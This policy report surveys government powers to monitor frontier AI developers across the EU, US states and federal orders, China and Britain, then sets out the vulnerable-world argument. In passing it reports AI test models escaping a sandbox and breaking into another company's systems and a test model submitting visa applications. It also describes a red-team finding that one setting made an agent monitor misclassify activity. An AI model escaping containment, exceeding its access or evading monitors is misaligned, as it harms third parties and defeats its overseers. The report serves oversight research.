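# State Monitoring of Frontier AI Developers: Powers, Arguments and Evidence

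## What state monitoring of AI developers means

State monitoring of AI developers is the regular gathering of information, by a government or on its behalf, about how companies build and use their most capable AI systems. It concerns frontier developers, the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Each has information that governments mostly lack about what its unreleased models can do, how they have misbehaved in tests, and what work they already do inside the company.

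A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, capable enough that it might endanger public safety. In training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers, called model weights, until the model does well at tasks such as predicting the next word of a text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps without a person prompting each one. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave.

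In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe an information deficit between industry and government. One effect, they write, was that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. A developer could plausibly train such a model unnoticed, though an unnoticed release is hard to picture.

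Even a government that wants to monitor AI developers may lack the staff to do so. In the United States, this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

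### An early proposal, and what has changed since

The case for government monitoring predates the worry about hidden models. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that AI products kept surprising governments, citing facial recognition, deepfakes and biased language systems. Officials learned about AI mainly by convening experts now and then, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow. Whittlestone was at the University of Cambridge and Clark was at Anthropic, which is now a frontier developer.

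Measurement is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring is measuring it continually so that changes become visible. For example, officials who tracked research on attacking and defending computer systems might notice that research on attack was advancing faster, and move funding to defence.

By today's standards, the proposal would give officials little access to developers. Whittlestone and Clark say in a footnote that they are not proposing privileged access to corporate information. Officials would test products that any customer can buy, read published papers and follow scores on standard tests. The most intrusive suggestion is to monitor where developers use large amounts of computing power, as an early warning of who is about to build a powerful system.

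Whittlestone and Clark also predicted what would happen if governments did nothing. Companies would deploy harmful products that governments had no tools to address, the gap in knowledge would widen and lead to hurried lawmaking, and private interests would fund their own monitoring schemes. Something like the third prediction has happened. In 2026, much of the closest outside scrutiny of frontier developers comes from private organisations working under agreements with the developers. The terms of those agreements determine whether the scrutiny serves narrow commercial interests, as Whittlestone and Clark feared it would.

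Giving officials the same access as customers was adequate when the troubling systems were products on the market, but it is much less adequate now. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing got out of their sandbox (a sealed test environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An official with only a customer's access could not have tested those models.

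### Monitoring and its neighbours

In this report, monitoring happens with the developer's knowledge, whereas surveillance is covert or collects information about people who are not its target. Regulation sets rules for conduct. Monitoring can help enforce those rules, but a government can also require reports without telling a company how to build anything. Licensing goes further by requiring a company to have the state's permission to carry out the activity.

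Nationalisation transfers ownership and control to the state. That looks unlikely for AI companies, some of which belong to corporations worth trillions of dollars. Some researchers in AI governance instead expect "soft nationalization", in which the state gradually gains control without taking ownership. The measures range from reporting duties and a permanent government liaison in the laboratory to government approval of large training runs and seats on the board. Monitoring is among the mildest. A reporting duty does not commit a government to the stronger measures, but the officials and channels that monitoring creates would probably make them easier to introduce.

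### The forms of monitoring

The table is ordered roughly from the least to the most intrusive form. Covert collection is surveillance under the definitions above, but it is included because states may use it when they cannot get the information openly.

| Form | What the state obtains | Who decides what it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | The same safety documents that any reader gets | The developer |
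| Confidential reports | Answers to set questions, trade secrets included | The state asks; the developer writes the answers |
| Demands for documents | Internal records, such as test results and incident logs | The state, if it knows what to ask for |
| Testing access | Results of officials' own evaluations | Officials pick the tests; the developer supplies the model |
| Outside audit | An independent assessor's findings on systems and practices | The assessor, within an agreed scope |
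| Resident inspection | Day-to-day observation on the premises | Inspectors, within legal limits |
| Continuous data from computing clusters | A running record of how much computing is under way, and where | Whoever designs the instruments |
| Covert intelligence collection | Whatever an agency can get without the developer's knowledge | The agency |

Researchers have worked out confidential reporting in the most detail. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers tell only the government about current and upcoming training runs. Developers would also share information about risks, near misses and safeguards with independent experts and with other developers that contribute reports. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) adds that such duties should probably be quite specific, and that regulators can write them themselves instead of leaving the task to standard-setting bodies, where industry has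 more influence.

Under the scheme, the recipient must have secure systems, technical competence, the authority to act and independence. Its independence is in some doubt in the United States. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the testing centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

A report also contains only what the developer thought to look for, which is the main reason to send in outsiders. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its own agents. METR found that changing a single software setting caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. Charnock and colleagues cite this as a flaw that outsiders would have been unlikely to find without knowing Anthropic's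 infrastructure. It is one finding from one small pilot, but it supports sending in outsiders because testing the model alone would not have exposed the flaw.

How much an auditor finds depends on the scope of its access. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give assessors from four organisations access to items such as source code and training data. A critic told Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must also involve OpenAI before it speaks substantively with employees outside a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the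 terms fall short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised.

The forms of monitoring also affect one another. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that expects the state to demand its auditors' notes may admit fewer auditors, or show them less.

### One training run, step by step

Suppose a developer is planning a successor to its best model and deciding on the design, the data and the amount of computing. Officials would learn nothing from published reports at this stage. Under a confidential scheme like the one above, they would receive a description of the planned training run, including what the developer intends to train the model to do.

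The next phase is pretraining, a long phase in which the model learns to predict text drawn from something close to the whole internet. An official with a data feed from the computing cluster could see that a very large job had started and how long it lasted, but not what the model was learning. Even the developer does not fully know this during pretraining. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a model's capabilities are hardest to establish while it is still being trained.

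The developer then post-trains the model, shaping its behaviour and often rewarding it for solving problems. The developer saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and officials with testing access could evaluate one if the developer handed it over. An on-site auditor could observe the training as it happens. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that researchers from Goodfire will analyse models during training runs under OpenAI's programme.

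Before release, the company uses the model internally to write code, run experiments or check other models. At this stage, the risk depends on the model itself, which systems it can reach and who is watching it. A state that tests only the finished version learns none of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo is one of OpenAI's assessors and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the sequence of events supports it.

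When a developer releases a model, it publishes its safety documents, which the state can read along with everyone else. The developer may then keep adjusting the model, combine it with others or give it new tools. If the duty to report applies to each new model, someone has to decide when the altered system counts as a new model.

### Company, model or use

Proposals for AI regulation usually attach legal duties to uses of AI, to models or to companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for companies. Their paper concerns regulation in general, but it applies directly to monitoring because they hold that the chief task of regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks.

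Their example of a law aimed at uses is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They read its definition of a decision as so broad that a small business posting a job advertisement on social media might have had to write an assessment. Regulating uses is also the wrong way to catch some dangers. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive, the businesses that use it are poorly placed to notice.

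A law that targets models puts the duty on their developers, but it needs a test for which models it covers. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, relied mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is a weaker guide to capability once developers improve models by other means. A test based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them, because finding one would trigger the duty, and this is a serious defect in a law meant to produce information.

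Some of what a government would want to know concerns the developer rather than any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a developer that guards a powerful algorithm badly and loses it to a foreign state, one that fails to vet staff who later sabotage its safety systems, and one that quietly abolishes an internal safeguard. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of process can suddenly make a safe product risky, and contrast both with drug makers, whose actions rarely make their pills more dangerous after shipping.

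One sample legal text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on the relevant research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company might have to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems it is training, storing or deploying, and report big decisions in between. Under this approach, nobody would need to decide what counts as a new model.

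A company might split itself up to stay under the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and banking regulators already have tests for common control, and that evasion would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a spending threshold would miss many of the people who matter, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

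The company still seems the best of these targets for gathering information, because so many of the relevant facts concern staff, security and internal use. It is also the broadest, and targeting it lets officials examine more of a firm than a rule about one product would. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on the separate question of how heavy the duties should be. They list possibilities ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

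### Looking and stopping

A government can have every power in the table without being able to halt a training run or block a release, and it can block releases even if it has little formal power to monitor developers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal policy from the advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If so, developers don't know what evidence would persuade the government to allow a release.

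Many proposals deliberately combine the two powers. *The Closing Window* proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks so that governments know when to restrain development, ideally before any system can automate AI research. Monitoring can also change developers' behaviour even when the government doesn't order a change. Kolt and colleagues expect developers who must report to invest more in safety, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to publish rankings of AI systems so that companies would compete on fairness.

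Private assessors can examine a developer closely without the state learning anything. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors report serious findings to a senior employee of the developer, then to its board or another oversight body, and to government only if those channels fail. The developer can also limit the assessors' access or do without them. A legal power to inspect developers would remove that choice. To justify such a power, a government has to show that the information would improve its decisions enough to outweigh the cost and the intrusion. If it wants to stop a company, it also has to show that what it found is dangerous enough to warrant the resulting loss.

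## The monitoring powers governments have now

The European Union comes closest to having such a power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a frontier developer, test its models and fine it for refusing. The United States government depends mostly on what developers agree to show it, although several states have passed reporting laws and the Federal Trade Commission can demand records in an investigation. China makes companies register and assess AI services that the public can use. Britain funds a testing body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has no statutory basis.

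A developer that refuses to comply with a compulsory power faces a penalty, but it can withdraw voluntary access without breaking the law. The difference is smaller in practice, because a company that sells to a government or needs its permission to export has other reasons to cooperate.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning that a failure or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute), and the Commission can designate other models. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so notice of a large planned run can be due before training is complete.

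Article 55 requires the company to test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its hardware. The company must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Under a code of practice that the Commission approved in 2025, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signing is optional, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

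Articles 90 to 93 let the Commission investigate further. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. With or without an alert, the Commission can use Article 91 to require the model's technical documentation, the records of tests and risk assessments, and anything else it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose and a deadline, which the Commission chooses because the Act fixes no standard period. Since enforcement began, the Commission has sent its first binding requests.

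If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can ask for access through an API, which other software uses to query the model, or for deeper technical access, including to the source code. Evaluation matters because a request for documents yields only what the company chose to record.

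Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The same ceiling applies to breaking the safety duties, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model. A developer therefore can't lower its maximum fine by withholding records that would expose a violation, though withholding them might still keep the violation from being discovered.

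The Act leaves gaps in monitoring. It excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The code of practice calls for signatories to consider risks over a model's whole life, but the Commission's authority over a model that a company uses only internally is less certain. These articles also do not give officials the power to enter a developer's premises. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

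### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model.

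Developers give other information only to the state. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The larger developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

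The internal-use summaries are unusual because most AI law applies only once a model is released. The Office can learn only a limited amount from them, because the developer decides how to assess the risk and writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the Office no power to request the underlying assessment or test the model.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that state laws do not cover what happened there. The deception clause might have applied, but only if the models' conduct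 showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also protects employees whose work concerns these risks. A developer can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. The larger developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These provisions may be more useful than the formal reports to a state with no inspectors, because an employee can describe a danger that the company's reports omit.

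The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour. A public lawsuit would probably matter more to such a company than the amount.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern the third parties that check AI systems. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. As introduced, neither bill gave officials a right to examine a developer directly.

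New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with the 15 days California usually allows. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. Giving this role to a financial regulator is consistent with Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

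Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. California and New York both rely on developers to describe themselves.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Congress has not passed an equivalent of these state laws. According to Axios, no federal statute defines an AI incident or specifies how to report one, who should investigate it or how long the investigation should take. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the incident reports it requires, but that option has little use until such a standard exists.

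The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can compel companies to give it information. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. In an investigation, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which is much like a subpoena, for documents, written answers and testimony. The FTC sets the deadline in each demand. If a company refuses, the FTC asks a federal court to order compliance, and a company that defies the order can be held in contempt. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports on their business without suspecting any of them of an offence.

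These powers predate AI and don't depend on a model's size, so a developer can't escape them by training below a threshold. But their subject matter limits their use for monitoring. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so an investigator who wants to know whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon must connect the question to such a practice, for example a false public claim about safety. Investigations also examine particular past conduct, while monitoring, as Whittlestone and Clark use the word, means measuring continually.

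### China and the United Kingdom

China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. During an inspection, the provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, how it labelled the data and how the algorithm works. It must also give officials technical help. Officials can issue warnings, order corrections, and suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the corrections or the case is serious.

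Officials in China can thus demand more detail about training data than most of their Western counterparts, but they do so for different reasons. The assessment focuses largely on the content a model produces, including content the state regards as subversive, and much less on whether the model might escape its developer's control. The rules also exempt research and development that does not serve the public in China, so, like the European law, they have difficulty covering models in internal use. However, other Chinese laws give the state broad rights to companies' cooperation, so officials could obtain more than the exemption suggests.

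In Britain, UK AISI tests models before and after release under agreements with their developers. Parliament has given it no right to demand a model, a document or an incident report, and a developer that stopped cooperating would face no fine. The government announced in 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. UK AISI therefore relies on developers finding its work useful, or at least finding it embarrassing to refuse. Its budget helps by paying for strong technical staff, who can find things that a developer's own teams missed.

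### The federal duty that lapsed

The United States government once had a compulsory reporting power aimed at frontier models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct and question industry for national defence. Companies had to report plans to train any model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They also had to disclose who held the model weights, how they protected them, and the results of their tests for dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

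In January 2024, the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using the power. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never completed it. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), President Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which also ended the duty to share test results.

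The 2023 duty applied earlier in development than most of the powers in force today, because it covered training runs that a company was still planning. Because it depended on an executive order, a new president could revoke it with a signature. Trump's later order on frontier models did not restore the duty, although the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explains that order, finds that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

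### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" but accepts that advanced AI raises new national security questions. It instructs federal agencies rather than developers.

Section 2, on defending computer systems, gave agencies 30 days to prioritise protecting government networks and to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would voluntarily coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the White House announced such a group in July. Officials may learn a lot from it about the flaws that AI models find in other people's software, but fairly little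 about the models themselves.

The monitoring provisions are in Section 3, under which agencies must build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

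Officials also had to design a voluntary framework, which the Congressional Research Service lists as due on 1 August 2026. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders.

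The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be some time before the public release. Officials could therefore see a model while there is still time to secure critical systems against it, but by then the developer might have been using it internally for weeks. The threshold also measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

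Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because Congress could still create a licence and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal authority untouched. But officials who wanted to block a release could not rely on section 3. If the advocacy group ARI is right that the administration regularly prevents releases, the administration's authority or leverage must come from somewhere else. The clause does not mention reporting, so a later duty to report would not contradict it.

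Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or commit further crimes once inside. It creates no offence and gives officials no routine access to developers, but it is the part of the order closest to compulsion because federal prosecutors can use grand juries to subpoena records. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

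The framework was final by September. Axios reports that it contained no process for public incident reporting, while the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's release of a model at its highest cybersecurity risk level were prompting calls for one. A White House official replied that work with industry to implement the framework was continuing.

### The testing agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has a longer record of pre-release access. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Its officials could run their own tests on unreleased models. The agreements imposed no fine for withdrawing.

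CAISI's position has weakened since. The Associated Press reports that its director lost the job in April 2026, within days of getting it, and that his successor resigned a few months later. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test results. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may want competent public testing, or may prefer one federal tester to many state ones, or both.

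Other agencies now do similar work. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA decides which models are covered, while the Commerce Department, through CAISI's parent institute, has only a consulting role. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a separate national security memo that required agencies to create a partnership with frontier developers by October 2026. The partners would exchange threat intelligence and jointly red-team systems, which means attacking them to expose their weaknesses. Involving more agencies may add expertise, but a warning given to one may not reach the others.

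How voluntary this access is depends on a developer's other dealings with the government. MyJoyOnline reports that senior members of Trump's staff met Anthropic's chief executive while the company was in a lawsuit with the Defense Department. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to drop safety guardrails for government use of its models. The administration has also directed an export-control order at Anthropic. A developer in that position might offer testing access to improve relations or withhold it because it distrusts the government, and neither motive would appear in the text of an agreement.

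### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open whether its steps might later become law.

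Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for dangerous skills in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and for unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

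Every layer of oversight under the accord reports within the company, and the auditors' reports go to the board. The accord appoints no government auditor and sets no common testing method. It may be quite valuable as a way to improve how developers govern themselves, but it amounts to little as state monitoring because officials have no stated right to read the findings. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

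The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

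*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the statement at greater length. In that version, the companies must announce only a roadmap and timeline for the technical controls by 31 December. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor hired on schedule may at first have no agreed minimum to audit against.

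On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff.

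Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biological risks and the control of models. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

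Michael's task is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and other problems. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to correct faults. But Stan reports that, according to the White House, no new laws or rules were discussed at their first meeting. A company that reports late would face official displeasure and whatever action the members' own agencies can take. Ferguson's agency, at least, can issue compulsory demands for documents.

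### The powers compared

| Power | Who holds it | Trigger | What the developer hands over | How fast | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | Systemic-risk model; serious incident; formal request | Incident reports, documents, access to the model and source code | Incidents without undue delay; requests by a set date | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
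| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general enforces | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP; heaviest duties also need revenue above $500 million | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger; summaries normally every three months | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | Safety incident at a large developer | Incident report | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
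| FTC demand | Federal Trade Commission | Investigation of business practices | Documents, answers, testimony | By the date in the demand | Court order, then contempt |
| China's generative AI rules | Cyberspace Administration of China | Public service that can shape opinion | Security assessment, algorithm filing, details of training data | Algorithm filing within ten working days of starting the service | Warning, correction order or suspension |
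| Executive Order 14409 | NSA designates models; federal agencies receive access | Developer volunteers a model | Access to a covered frontier model | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None in the order |
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | The two testing bodies | Agreement with the developer | Models for testing | As agreed | No fine |
| White House Accord | No agency has a stated right to the findings | Company signs | Audit findings, to its own board | First steps by 31 December 2026 | None in law |

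Whether a developer must report an incident like the Hugging Face break-in depends heavily on dates and definitions. When the break-in happened in July 2026, the Commission could not yet enforce its rules, federal agencies were still designing their framework, and the Super Intelligence Force did not exist. California's law was in force but probably did not require a report. If a similar break-in happened now, a developer that had signed the European code might have five days to report a serious security breach, if the duty covers unreleased models. US federal officials would expect a prompt warning, but no federal incident law would require one.

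Most of these powers also apply around the time of a model's release. Before a training run, the Commission may receive notice that a large model is coming, but the American government no longer has a right to such notice. During pretraining, no Western government routinely sees what is happening. The Commission or the FTC could demand records, but would first have to know what to ask for. Once the company is using the model internally, the only regular report these laws specifically require is California's summary, which the developer writes about itself.

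## The argument from small groups with catastrophic means

California's rules on catastrophic risk and the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 both partly reflect the fear that an AI model could let a handful of people do damage that used to take an army. The argument for monitoring that rests on this fear is older than the models. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology is putting mass harm within reach of individuals and small groups.
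2. Among the many people who gain the means, a few will want to use them.
3. The threat of punishment won't stop those few, and punishing them afterwards comes too late.
4. So the state must be able to see what small groups are doing before they act.

The conclusion is about watching people in general. Getting from there to watching AI developers takes a further step.

The computer scientist Bill Joy made a well-known version of the argument in *Wired* magazine in 2000. The law professor Lawrence Lessig summarises Joy's worry in *Insanely Destructive Devices* (2004). An atomic bomb is extremely hard to build, and building one produces only one weapon, but an engineered virus would become easier to make and could copy itself. The British astronomer Martin Rees argued in *Our Final Century* (2003) that one person's malice or mistake might soon be enough to cause a catastrophe. In *The Future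 of Violence* (2015), Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum wrote that cheap technology was giving individuals powers of attack that had belonged to states. They also argued against treating liberty and security as opposites.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the argument its fullest form. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one.

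He defines the hypothesis as the claim that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

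The semi-anarchic default condition roughly describes the world today. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. They also have no reliable way to solve their most serious coordination problems with each other. People's motives vary so widely that some people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

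Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment, "easy nukes". In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he could have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why. A government might have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have worked out the reason. In the optimistic scenario, states would have responded to the destruction of several cities by confiscating glass and batteries, raiding homes and paying informers, while in the pessimistic one order would have broken down altogether.

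A technology can pose this danger even if it is harder to use than that. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. So the danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm each attack does.

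Besides small groups, he considers dangers such as weapons that favor whichever state strikes first and pollution that builds up from many people's ordinary choices. Watching citizens does little to stop a state from attacking, and he thinks stronger domestic control might make wars between states more likely.

### The arithmetic of many groups

Suppose that N groups have the means to cause a catastrophe and that each has the same chance, q, of causing one in any given year. The chance that a particular group does not is 1 − q. If the groups act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times, so the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is:

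1 − (1 − q)^N

Over several years, the exponent becomes N times the number of years. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula, with different letters, to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can end it.

If 1,000 groups each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the risk of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5% a year and 63% over ten years. With 10 such groups, it is 0.1% a year. The table gives the yearly risk for a wider range of values.

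| Groups with the means (N) | q = 1 in a million | q = 1 in 100,000 | q = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

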